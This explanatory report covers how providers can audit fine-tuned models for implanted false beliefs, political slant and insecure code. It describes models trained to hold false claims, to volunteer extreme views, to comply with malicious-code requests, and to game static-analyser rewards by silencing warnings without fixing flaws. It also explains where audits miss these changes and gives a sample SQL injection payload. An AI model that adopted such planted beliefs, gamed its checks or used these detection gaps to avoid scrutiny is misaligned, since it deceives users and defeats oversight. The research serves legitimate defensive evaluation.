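The model's declared purpose is the easiest place to start. If a customer is building a dosing assistant for vets, the provider should test the model on animal drug doses. The provider should also test high-stakes subjects such as medicine and electrical safety, whatever the declared purpose.

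Some of these subjects are small enough to cover almost completely. For example, a reference table might list 2,000 drugs with five facts about each, such as the maximum dose. Asking about each fact in three wordings takes 30,000 short questions, which a computer can manage. The checker can also ask the parent the same questions and keep only the answers that changed. If ordinary fine-tuning changes one answer in a hundred, about 300 would still need checking. Requiring the same wrong answer in all three wordings would cut that number, but would also miss edits that change the answer in only one or two.

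Falsehoods are most likely to last where the parent model already rated them plausible, so a checker can concentrate on questions where the parent rates the true answer only slightly more likely than the false one. The parent is little help as a reference for events after its training data ended. Asked about such events, Slocum and colleagues' parent model declined to answer about half the time, and the fine-tuned models declined about a fifth of the time. A new willingness to answer is worth investigating, but honest training on recent news would also produce it.

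A fine-tuned model's answers sometimes reveal the topic of its false belief. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and it mentioned the drug when asked how regulators assess treatments for rare diseases. Asking models whether they held any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted claim, because the training documents had described it as surprising. Asking directly which false claim they had learned worked poorly, but a four-turn interview by a second model worked better. Comparing a model's activations with its parent model's can also help identify the topic. All these signs depend on the wording and mix of the training text, so a model that shows none of them may still hold a false belief.

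The bushfire results suggest that checkers could search by topic instead of by claim. Of the 15 false answers, 13 came from questions that did not mention arson, so a checker who knew only that the topic was bushfires could have found the false claim. At the lowest rate, 2 false answers in 12, a dozen open questions would miss it about one time in nine. Covering a thousand topics would take 12,000 questions each to the original and fine-tuned models. A judge model could then list the claims that appear only in the fine-tuned model's answers. Most of those claims would probably be harmless, because customers fine-tune models partly to teach them new things, and someone would still have to check which are false.

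## Measuring political slant after fine-tuning

A checker can rarely mark a single political answer as wrong, because a question such as how high income tax should be has no correct answer to look up, as a factual question does. Ideological slant appears only as a lean across many answers, so the checker has to decide how to measure the lean and how much is too much. Researchers use several instruments, and two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite order.

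### Forced-choice questionnaires

Many studies use the Political Compass Test, a public online quiz of 62 statements about the economy, religion, sex and society. For each statement, the respondent picks one of four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. The test then scores the respondent on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to +10.

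The quiz's owners have not published the scoring formula, but *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) uses a reverse-engineered version. Each answer carries a weight, with 17 statements counting towards the economic score and 45 towards the social one. The formula sums the weights, scales the sum down, and includes a fixed offset of 0.38 on the economic axis and 2.41 on the social axis. The designers' weights and offsets therefore determine where the centre of the compass falls, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a model is neutral.

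Gurgurov and colleagues gave the quiz to seven open models in 14 languages, using 11 wordings of the instruction. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, especially in English. But the smaller of two Aya Expanse models, with 8 billion parameters, scored as right-wing and authoritarian when it answered in Turkish.

Official evaluations of foreign models show a similar dependence on language. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scores models by the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that their answers agree with. Its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) reports that this open-weight Chinese model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. An earlier NIST evaluation found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American reference models.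 Both evaluations compare finished models from different developers, so they don't measure the effect of fine-tuning. But a fine-tuned copy of Kimi K2 Thinking may well inherit its slant, and testing the copy only in English would reveal little of it.

The rest of the prompt also affects a model's answers. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the quiz while playing 200,000 invented characters. The characters' descriptions alone spread the largest models' positions over up to 49% of the compass, compared with 14% to 35% for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A provider should therefore run a slant test both with and without the standing instructions the customer plans to use.

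### A questionnaire that moves for the wrong reasons

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examined whether political content in fine-tuning data changes these scores. They fine-tuned four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets, two for each of four tasks: classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. One dataset in each pair contained strongly political text and the other neutral text. They then gave the quiz to the original and fine-tuned models, using ten prompt wordings and eight combinations of text-generation settings, and obtained 2,693 complete results.

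Text-generation settings, such as temperature, made almost no difference. Prompt wording changed the scores significantly for all four models, and so did fine-tuning, except on Falcon's economic score. The political content of the training data made no distinct difference. Four models, four tasks and two axes give 32 comparisons between a parent and a model trained on political text, and another 32 for neutral text. Counting from Kamal and colleagues' figures, 24 of the political comparisons and 26 of the neutral ones showed a significant shift. They found a similar pattern on another popular quiz, 8 Values.

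So a checker who compares a fine-tuned model only with its parent on this quiz could flag a customer whose data has nothing to do with politics. The experiment is weaker evidence that the quiz would miss a model with a real slant, because counting significant shifts ignores their size, which may have differed. When Gemma learned to classify text, the shift in its social score was only marginally significant with neutral data (p = 0.04) but highly significant with political data (p below 10⁻¹³). Learning to summarise political articles also doesn't necessarily teach a model to take a side.

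A forced choice also hides the difference between leaning and declining to answer. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, wrote 105 prompts that allow open answers and had a judge model sort each answer into agreement, disagreement or "prefer not to answer". They first estimate the chance that a model declines item i:

P(decline) = e^(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)) / (1 + e^(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)))

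Here θ describes the model, βᵢ is the value of θ at which a model declines item i half the time, and αᵢ is how sharply the item separates models. They then fit a related formula to the answers the models gave. To fix the ends of the scale, they fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model to be liberal or conservative. They concluded that off-the-shelf models often avoid political questions rather than take a side.

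Fine-tuning often makes a model refuse less, so its average political lean may not be comparable with its parent's. If the parent declines half of the political questions and the fine-tuned model answers all of them, the two averages come from different sets of questions. A checker should report how often each model declined alongside its lean, and compare leans on the questions that both answered.

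A score near the centre may also mean that a model's answers barely depend on what the statements say. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesises that this is why the smallest models often score there, and treats it as separate from real centrism. A checker can test for it by reversing some statements and seeing whether the answers reverse.

Questionnaires also record only stated opinions. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned three models towards five positions, from Progressive-Left to Conservative-Right. They then had the models vote on bills from the US Congress and compared the votes with those of politicians who hold each position. Telling the fine-tuned models which ideology to adopt added little to the effect of the training. A test of a trained-in slant therefore doesn't need to mention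 the ideology.

### Open questions and paired prompts

Most users ask open questions, so developers have moved towards tests that resemble ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded to range from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and declining to answer without good reason.

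The highest average bias scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a checker can't treat every score above zero as evidence of slant. The score measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so left-slanted and right-slanted fine-tunes could get the same score. Comparing scores on the liberal and conservative versions of a prompt may reveal the direction, but not reliably, because charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones in every model family.

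Paired prompts compare the two sides more directly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One pair might ask for the case for Democratic health policy and then the case for the Republican one. A judge model rates whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and evidence, so a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other scores poorly. The judge also records whether answers acknowledge the opposing view and whether the model refuses.

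Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored between 94% and 97% for even-handedness, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The results don't seem to depend much on using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, since GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. However, the two judge models could share a political lean, so their agreement doesn't prove the verdicts are right.

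A paired test can miss a slant that appears only when the user doesn't ask for a particular side. A fine-tuned model might write equally good essays for both parties on request but give a one-sided answer when a user asks what causes poverty. Anthropic also notes that its test covers mainly American politics and only one answer at a time.

### Counting partisan phrases

The oldest kind of instrument needs no judge model at all. It scores a text by how much its vocabulary resembles that of politicians on each side. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro developed a well-known version for newspapers. For each phrase p, they fit a line to its frequency f in the speech of each member of Congress c, whose ideology is y:

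f(p, c) = a(p) + b(p) · y(c)

A phrase such as "death tax" has a slope b(p) that points towards Republicans, and "estate tax" has one that points towards Democrats. The slant of a new text n is then the ideology that best explains its phrases:

slant(n) = Σ b(p) · [f(p, n) − a(p)] / Σ b(p)²

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) built a similar dictionary from the 2021 Congressional Record because earlier studies had relied on the 2005 record. They applied the dictionary to millions of Reddit comments, not to fine-tuned models.

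A checker could run this score over thousands of answers at almost no expense, and anyone could reproduce the result. But partisan vocabulary goes out of date, and a text that quotes an opponent's slogan to reject it gets the same score as one that endorses it. A model can also produce arguments for low taxes on capital in the language of an economics journal, without using any politician's phrases. This last weakness is serious because the best evidence on slant from fine-tuning comes from data written in that style.

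### What a few hundred harmless-looking answers did

Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced economics answers described at the start, 200 in each set. They also wrote 100 answers about music in two versions. On a question about choosing between country and hip-hop, the right-coded answer favors country because its stories feel real, and the left-coded answer describes hip-hop as the most inventive genre in decades. Three more datasets of 100 answers each cover food safety. One is accurate, one is accurate but written in the voice of a wellness magazine, and one is pseudoscience, the only set in the study with plainly false content.

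To measure the effect, a judge model gave each answer a lean score s between 0 (right) and 1 (left). For question p and topic area k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned) − s̄ₖ(p, parent)

where s̄ is the average over repeated answers. A negative shift is a move to the right. The researchers averaged the shifts over the questions in each topic area and counted how many areas had moved significantly, which they call the breadth of the effect. The table shows five of the ten areas, none of them about economics.

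| Topic | Right-leaning economics data | Left-leaning economics data | Balanced economics data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Health | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of all ten areas | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |

The right-leaning and left-leaning models moved significantly in every area. They also shifted on everyday matters such as holidays and food, but hardly at all on questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Part of the change may be shallow, because the models also shifted on questions such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The parent model chose the "right" option (right, clockwise or starboard, with east as a control) 47% of the time, compared with 54% to 55% for models trained on right-leaning data and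 39% to 42% for models trained on left-leaning data.

Datasets that were not obviously political also shifted the model's slant. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on fifty answers in the style of a human-resources consultant moved it 0.15 to the left, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did on the same measure. Answers to 62 practical business questions, on subjects such as pricing and revenue forecasts, produced about three-quarters of the shift in either direction.

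Harmful fine-tuning could not be detected from mathematics scores in most of the models. The parent model scored 94.6% on GSM8K, and every fine-tuned model scored within one point of that except the pseudoscience model, which scored 16.2 points lower.

### Lean and extremity

A model can have a political slant without saying anything extreme, so Graham and colleagues measured extremity separately. They wrote 85 prompts on subjects that attract far-right views, and many of the prompts push the model towards such a view. They had a judge score the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. They also asked eight neutral questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each, and counted the extreme answers.

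| Training data | Extremity on the 85 far-right prompts | Extreme answers to neutral questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 0.09 | 0% |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0% |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 28% |
| Economics, right-leaning, in a chat assistant's tone | 0.29 | 2% |
| Music, right-coded | 0.65 | 51% |
| Food safety, pseudoscience | 0.63 | 69% |

The balanced model scored as high as the right-leaning one on the 85 leading prompts, although its data had no lean. In a rerun with five answers per prompt, the balanced model scored 0.29 and the right-leaning one 0.40 on the same scale, compared with 0.14 for the parent. The balanced model therefore still showed more than half of the right-leaning model's rise. The neutral questions separated the two far more clearly, at 0% for the balanced model and 28% for the right-leaning one. With neutral questions, a model that goes along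 with leading prompts is less likely to be mistaken for one that volunteers extreme views.

These percentages are rough because they come from only eight questions. The 95% interval runs from 7% to 48% for the right-leaning economics model and from 23% to 80% for the right-coded music model. The music model's answers were extreme in every sample about Asian people but in only 5% of samples about gay marriage. The researchers trained one model on each dataset, so the intervals also don't include variation between training runs, which other researchers have found to be large.

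Rewriting the right-leaning economics answers in a chat assistant's tone, without changing their content, cut the model's extreme answers from 28% to 2%. On a forced-choice test, however, the chat-tone model chose the left-coded option only 27% of the time, compared with 23% for the academic version and 60% for the balanced one. A check that looked only for extreme answers would pass the chat-tone model, even though it leans right almost as much as the academic version.

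### Can a provider preview the slant?

A provider that holds the customer's data could try to predict the effect before training. Graham and colleagues did this with few-shot prompting. They put five training examples into the parent model's prompt, told the model to keep the same style and values on every topic, and asked it the test questions, repeating this with five different draws of examples. They call any additional shift from fine-tuning amplification.

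On new economics questions, prompting the parent model with examples reproduced almost the entire shift from fine-tuning, −0.22 out of −0.23 for the right-leaning data and +0.22 out of +0.26 for the left-leaning data. On the ten other topics, the left-leaning examples shifted the parent by about +0.15 on average, close to the +0.19 from fine-tuning. The right-leaning examples shifted it by only about −0.01 on average, compared with −0.20 from fine-tuning. On criminal justice, they moved the parent 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning moved it 0.31 to the right.

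Graham and colleagues say that few-shot prompting indicates the direction in which fine-tuning will generalise, but their figures support this only for the left-leaning data. With the right-leaning data, a provider would have seen a clear warning only on economics and the environment. They suggest that fine-tuning can overcome safety training in a way that prompting can't. Five examples may also be too few to overcome GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left. A shift under few-shot prompting is therefore a reason to investigate further, but the absence of one doesn't rule out a shift after fine-tuning.

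The researchers also tried to reduce the slant by mixing the economics data with an equal number of ordinary how-to answers. This halved the average shift to the left and cut the shift to the right from −0.20 to −0.02. Many commercial datasets contain such a mixture, so the slant in a typical customer's model may be smaller than these experiments suggest, and harder to measure.

### Scoring without a judge

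Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and also used it to judge the resulting models' answers, so the judge's own political lean could have distorted the scores. They therefore turned 159 questions into choices between a left-coded and a right-coded option, varied which one was labeled A, and counted the letters each model chose. The right-leaning economics model picked the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the left-leaning model 84%, so the main result doesn't depend on the judge.

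On a smaller model, the choice of instrument made more difference. The researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google.

| Economics data used to train Gemma | Average lean score from the judge (1 = left) | Left-coded choices |
|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 0.582 | 38.6% |
| Right-leaning | 0.543 | 20.7% |
| Balanced | 0.521 | 32.1% |
| Left-leaning | 0.668 | 45.5% |

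The judge's scores showed the balanced data moving Gemma further to the right than the right-leaning data did, while the forced choices showed the right-leaning data moving it nearly three times as far as the balanced data. A checker who used the balanced model as a matched control and relied only on the judge would conclude that the right-leaning content had pushed Gemma slightly to the left. Using both measures would at least show that something is wrong with one of them.

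### What counts as zero

The midpoint of a scale is an arbitrary zero, so some researchers compare models with people. OpinionsQA, a benchmark of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, records how Americans of each party answered. For a group G, the model's agreement is

Rep(G) = 1 − average over questions of d(model's answers, G's answers)

where d is the distance between the two spreads of answers, from 0 (identical) to 1 (as far apart as the options allow). Subtracting Rep(Republicans) from Rep(Democrats) gives the lean. GPT-4.1 itself scored +0.047, so it is somewhat closer to Democrats. Left-leaning economics data raised the lean to +0.072, and right-coded music data turned it around to −0.058.

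The right-leaning economics model scored +0.008, almost exactly midway between the parties. If zero means equal closeness to both, right-leaning training made GPT-4.1 more neutral, yet the same model gave extreme answers to 28% of neutral questions. The change was worst on race in America, but the survey showed almost no partisan lean on that subject, with scores of 0.00 for the left-leaning model and +0.01 for the right-leaning one. An average score near the midpoint can miss a model that gives moderate answers to survey questions and extreme ones in conversation.

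Using the parent as zero avoids having to define neutrality, but it brings the parent's lean into the result. Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right in all ten topic areas. Graham and colleagues read this as a sign that balanced economics data is right-coded relative to GPT-4.1. Splitting the shift on criminal justice between training and content, with the balanced model as the matched control, gives

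right-leaning data: −0.32 = −0.11 + (−0.21)

left-leaning data: +0.20 = −0.11 + 0.31

The right-leaning data appears to have a much larger effect than the left-leaning data when we measure the shift from the parent, but the left-leaning data had the larger effect when we measured from the control. The shift from the parent is what the customer's users will notice when the new model replaces the old one, while the shift from the control is better evidence of what the dataset contains.

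However, a control's neutrality depends on the judgment of the people who write it. They have to decide what a balanced answer about wealth taxes looks like, and a reviewer from either party might dispute their choice. A provider could reduce this problem by building two controls, one from equal numbers of mirrored left and right answers and one from data with no politics, and treating a shift as real only if it is larger than the shift in both controls.

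People who download a fine-tuned model without its parent can still ask it neutral questions and count the extreme answers, because the parent's rate in the experiment was 0% and a high rate is alarming whatever the parent did. For milder slants, they have to compare the model with survey respondents or other public models, and some of the slant they find may come from the original developer.

### Slant or customisation

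A customer may want a model with a point of view. A campaign group might fine-tune an assistant to explain its policies, and a religious publisher might want answers that reflect its teaching. Anthropic says businesses that build on Claude through its API don't have to follow its even-handedness standard and can configure the model to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. A checker can't tell from a slant score whether the customer intended the slant or whether users know about it.

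A provider can check whether a model's political lean stays within the subject the customer declared by scoring the model separately on that subject and on everything else. A human-resources assistant that recommends flexible working on grounds of fairness is doing what the firm asked for, but the firm probably did not ask for it to move left on criminal justice as well. The average shift on unrelated topics, divided by the shift on new questions about the training subject, gives a rough measure of how far the lean spreads. This ratio was about 0.9 for the right-leaning economics model and 0.75 for the left-leaning one, so most of the shift carried over to unrelated topics.

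A high ratio is a reason to tell the customer, who may not have known about the slant. It's not evidence of bad faith, since the unintended slant in Graham and colleagues' commercial-style datasets spread just as widely. Extreme answers to neutral questions call for a stricter response, because a legitimate customer who is open about their point of view would rarely want a product that produces theories about race unprompted.

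A provider checking for slant also needs to know whether it comes from fine-tuning or from the system prompt. A customer can slant a model with a system prompt alone, so a provider who tests the fine-tuned model only with that prompt in place may wrongly attribute the slant to fine-tuning. Testing the parent model with the same prompt separates the two effects.

### A slant on one issue

The economics results suggest that a slant usually spreads, as harmful behaviour does in emergent misalignment. But all the datasets in that study were one-sided across a whole subject or persona, so the results don't rule out a model that is slanted on a single question, such as gun control or the status of Taiwan, and answers everything else as its parent model does.

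A broad test dilutes a slant on one topic, just as a refusal test dilutes the effect of unlocking one hazard category. Anthropic's paired test has about nine pairs per topic. If a model became completely one-sided on one topic, its overall even-handedness would fall by 1/150, or 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the gaps between models that Anthropic calls very small. OpenAI's test has five questions per topic out of about 500, so the worst possible answers on one topic would raise the average by at most 0.01.

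Shifts in opposite directions on different topics can also cancel out when averaged. Graham and colleagues trained one model on snobbish answers praising classical music. It moved 0.19 to the right on personal relationships and 0.08 to the left on the environment, but its average shift over the ten topics was only about −0.03. A checker who saw only that average would conclude that the model's slant had barely changed.

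Scoring each topic separately helps here, as it does with hazard categories. Suppose an even-handed model fails 5% of pairs by chance, and the checker flags any topic where at least four of the nine pairs fail. With 150 topics, this rule would wrongly flag about 9% of harmless models. It would have a more than 99% chance of catching a topic where the model fails 80% of pairs, and about a 75% chance of catching one where it fails half. Retesting flagged topics with new pairs would remove most of the false alarms.

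The calculation assumes that the test covers the issue. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a shift on a dimension they didn't think to test, and a set of questions about American politics may not cover a land dispute in another country. NIST needed a dedicated set of questions to measure agreement with Chinese party narratives. A provider can take extra topics from the customer's training data, including subjects that the declared purpose doesn't explain. Someone who has only the finished model has to guess the topics from its intended users, their countries and languages, and should write new questions on them instead of relying on a standard quiz.

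## Code that works but is insecure

Ideological slant is a pattern across many answers, but a single program can contain a serious security flaw. The flaw is still easy to miss because the program does what the user asked.

The standard textbook example is a function that looks up a user by name in a database. Here are two ways to write it in Python:

```python
# Version A: joins the name into the command
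def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

# Version B: sends the name separately
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()

# Functional test: both versions pass
assert find_user(db, "alice") == [(1,)]
```

A functional test checks that ordinary input gives the expected output. If someone types `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the quotation mark in version A ends the name early and the database reads the rest as a condition that is always true, so it returns every user. Version B treats the whole string as an odd name and returns nothing. The flaw in version A is called SQL injection. A functional test would catch it only by luck, for instance if it looked up someone named O'Brien, whose apostrophe crashes version A.

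Coding benchmarks such as HumanEval use only functional tests, so a model loses no points for writing insecure code that works. *DualGauge* (2025), which introduces a benchmark with both functional and security tests, describes functional tests as "structurally blind" to this kind of failure. Refusal tests don't detect it either, because the coding request is harmless.

Fine-tuning on insecure code often causes broader misbehaviour, but a checker can't rely on that to detect the fine-tuning. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and found that a model can learn to write it while its general abilities and its behaviour on alignment tests stay close to the original model's.

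### Refusing to write malware is a different skill

Research on fine-tuning often uses "code safety" to mean refusing requests for malicious code. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested them on malicious-code requests from three benchmarks. On average, the models complied with 95% of these requests, or 23% when trained with a method designed to preserve refusals. The team also used CySecBench, a set of cybersecurity prompts, for harmful training examples and to examine the models' activations. They measured ordinary coding ability with HumanEval.

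None of these tests measures whether a model writes secure code when asked for ordinary code. A model that refused every request for malware but always wrote version A would get a perfect safety score in this study, and its HumanEval score would not necessarily drop. A model that has stopped refusing requests altogether may still write version B every time.

In one experiment, harmful examples from general domains weakened refusals of malicious code more than harmful examples about code did. A provider therefore can't assume that only a coding dataset threatens a coding model's refusals. To find out whether the model writes secure code, the provider has to examine the code itself.

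### Searching code for known patterns

A static analyser reads a program without running it and reports the lines that match its rules. One rule might flag any database command built by joining strings, which would catch version A. Bandit and Semgrep mainly match patterns like this, while CodeQL also traces data from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. Static analysers are fast and need little compute. But a pattern can't show whether a joined string came from a stranger or from the programmer's own settings file, and it can't detect a missing permission check.

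*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares two analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human reviewers on 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote. Each task invited one particular weakness, and the reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the programs. Semgrep flagged 40%, but only 52% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable, and it missed 46% of the vulnerable ones. Its total was close to the reviewers' because it had about as many false alarms as misses. CodeQL flagged 20% of the programs, and 67% of those were vulnerable, but it missed 66% of the vulnerable programs.

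Errors this large hide most of a real change. As with refusal scores, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by (1 − a − b), where a is now the share of secure programs that the tool wrongly flags and b the share of vulnerable programs that it misses. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures imply

Semgrep: 1 − 0.31 − 0.46 = 0.23

CodeQL: 1 − 0.11 − 0.66 = 0.23

If fine-tuning raised the true rate of vulnerable code by 20 percentage points, either tool would show a rise of less than 5 points, assuming the tool makes the same errors on both models' code. A tool could do better if the fine-tuned model tends to produce a flaw with an obvious pattern, like version A, and much worse if it tends to produce one that no rule describes.

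*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly poor results with newer models. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs and compared the alerts with separate security verdicts, which came from security tests on SecEvalPlus, real attacks on BaxBench and a judge model on RiskyPy. The table gives percentages for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

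| Benchmark | Working programs that are insecure | Insecure programs that the analysers flag | Flagged programs that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0 | 4.2 | 75.0 |
| BaxBench | 41.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| RiskyPy | 45.5 | 93.8 | 47.6 |

Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern that a rule could match, so the analysers missed nearly all of them. BaxBench asks for complete web applications, and the analysers' most common alert there was for a network setting that the task requires, so the flagged applications were no easier to attack than the rest. RiskyPy includes only tasks where an analyser had flagged a model's solution, so the analysers caught most of its insecure programs. Even there, about half of the flagged programs were secure.

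Fewer alerts don't necessarily mean safer code either. Lunghi and colleagues tried several ways of feeding alerts back to models as they wrote or revised programs. On RiskyPy, the feedback significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the judge model confirmed a significant gain in security in only two. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) notes that developers often use static analysis as a training reward, which can favour rewrites that silence a warning without removing the flaw. A customer who trained a model this way could honestly believe it was secure, and a checker using the same analyser would agree.

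A judge model can consider a program's purpose, but its verdicts vary with the wording of its instructions, and it doesn't observe the program running. Human experts also disagree. When Lunghi and colleagues asked two engineers to classify the same 50 programs, the engineers agreed on only 33. One called 30 programs secure and the other called 17 secure. The judge model agreed with each engineer more often than they agreed with each other. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed almost perfectly, probably because they looked for one named weakness in each program, while the two engineers had to decide whether a program contained any exploitable flaw. Asking about one named flaw at a time will probably get more consistent verdicts from both people and judge models.

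### Attacking the program

A dynamic security test runs the program and gives it input an attacker would use. For the function above, the test would send the odd name and fail any version that returned users. A program fails only if it misbehaves, so false alarms should be much rarer than with static analysis. But each test covers only the attack its writer thought of, so a program that passes may have another flaw.

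The checker also has to test whether the same program works, because a broken program can be impossible to attack. When Lunghi and colleagues fed alerts to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash as it wrote BaxBench applications, the share that their attacks broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The model often responded to the alert about the network setting by writing applications that accepted no outside connections, which shut out both users and attackers. Fine-tuning that damages a model's coding ability could make its code look safer in the same way.

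CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five programming languages, tests both properties on every program. Each task describes an ordinary function without mentioning security. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, use it to compute two measures. Out of n programs, let p be the number that work and b the number that both work and resist the attack. Then

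functionality-security gap = (p − b) / n

conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) / p

The gap is the share of all attempts that work but are insecure. The conditional rate is the share of working programs that are insecure, and it is better for comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent. Suppose the parent writes 800 working programs in 1,000 attempts, and 200 of those programs are insecure. If the fine-tuned model writes 600 working programs in 1,000 attempts, and 150 of those are insecure, the gap falls from 20% to 15% only because fewer programs work. The conditional rate is 25% for both models.

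Several other benchmarks combine the two kinds of test. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 98 tasks drawn from Alibaba's software. Security experts wrote the attacks, and a judge model handles cases that no test can settle. A review, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), lists SecRepoBench, with 318 tasks in C and C++, and Last Secure Code, with 450 newly written tasks. New tasks are useful because a fine-tuned model may have trained on the public ones.

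### Unmodified models write insecure code too

Parent models usually refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a fine-tuned model that complies with nearly all of them stands out. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code stands out less, because unmodified models also write it. Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 unmodified models attempt each CWEval task 100 times. Among the newest flagship models, the gap between code that worked and code that was also secure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model family had improved since its first version in the study, but none had eliminated the gap.

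Other sets of tasks give very different rates:

- *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) reports vulnerable code in about 4% of answers to ordinary coding tasks for four base models.
- *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) found that between a quarter and a third of first attempts were insecure, and up to 45% in C and C#.
- *CIPHER* (2026) found vulnerabilities in 56% to 89% of answers about cryptography, although a third of its prompts use insecure wording.

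Normal scores vary between models, so a checker can't judge a fine-tuned model by its score alone. A fine-tune of GPT-5.6 Sol that doubled its parent's gap to 26% would still score slightly better than the unmodified Gemini 3.1 Pro. The checker has to compare the fine-tuned model with its parent, using the same tasks, languages and prompts.

Even with the parent available, a high base rate leaves less room for an increase. Let r be the share of the parent's working programs that are insecure, and q the chance that the fine-tuned model adds a flaw to a program that would otherwise have been secure. The fine-tuned model's rate is

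r′ = r + (1 − r)q

so the rise is (1 − r)q. The table shows what happens when q is 20%, with parents' rates similar to those in the studies above.

| Parent's rate | Fine-tuned model's rate | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 23.2% | 19.2 |
| 30% | 44.0% | 14.0 |
| 62% | 69.6% | 7.6 |
| 87% | 89.6% | 2.6 |

The same harmful training produces a rise of 19 points on one set of tasks and less than 3 on another. At the error rates above, using Semgrep or CodeQL on the 30% case would reduce the measured rise from 14 points to about 3. Rises this small also take many more programs to detect.

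The most useful tasks let the fine-tuned model make a mistake that its parent usually avoids. Very hard tasks leave little room for the flaw rate to rise, while a task such as sorting a list gives the model little opportunity to add a flaw. Log injection is a poor choice for most models. It happens when a program writes a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Santos de Moura and colleagues found it in nearly all the relevant working programs from every model family, so a fine-tuned model that always left this flaw would look like its parent and do little extra harm.

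An overall security score can also hide a change confined to one kind of flaw, just as an average refusal rate can hide a loss of refusals in one hazard category. CWEval covers 31 weaknesses with 119 tasks, about four each. If a model began failing all four tasks for one weakness and changed nowhere else, its gap would rise by at most 3.4 points. Reporting each weakness separately would show the change, but some weaknesses have only one or two tasks, so the checker would need to write more tasks.

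Security varies between ordinary versions of a model, so a rise in one weakness isn't proof that someone trained the model to write vulnerable code. GPT-5.6 Luna is less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined most closely. In another case, the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek got worse at protecting their code against inputs that exhaust a computer's resources. Earlier models had solved the task with a plain text search, while the newer ones treated the user's search text as a regular expression, a kind of pattern that an attacker can make extremely slow to match.

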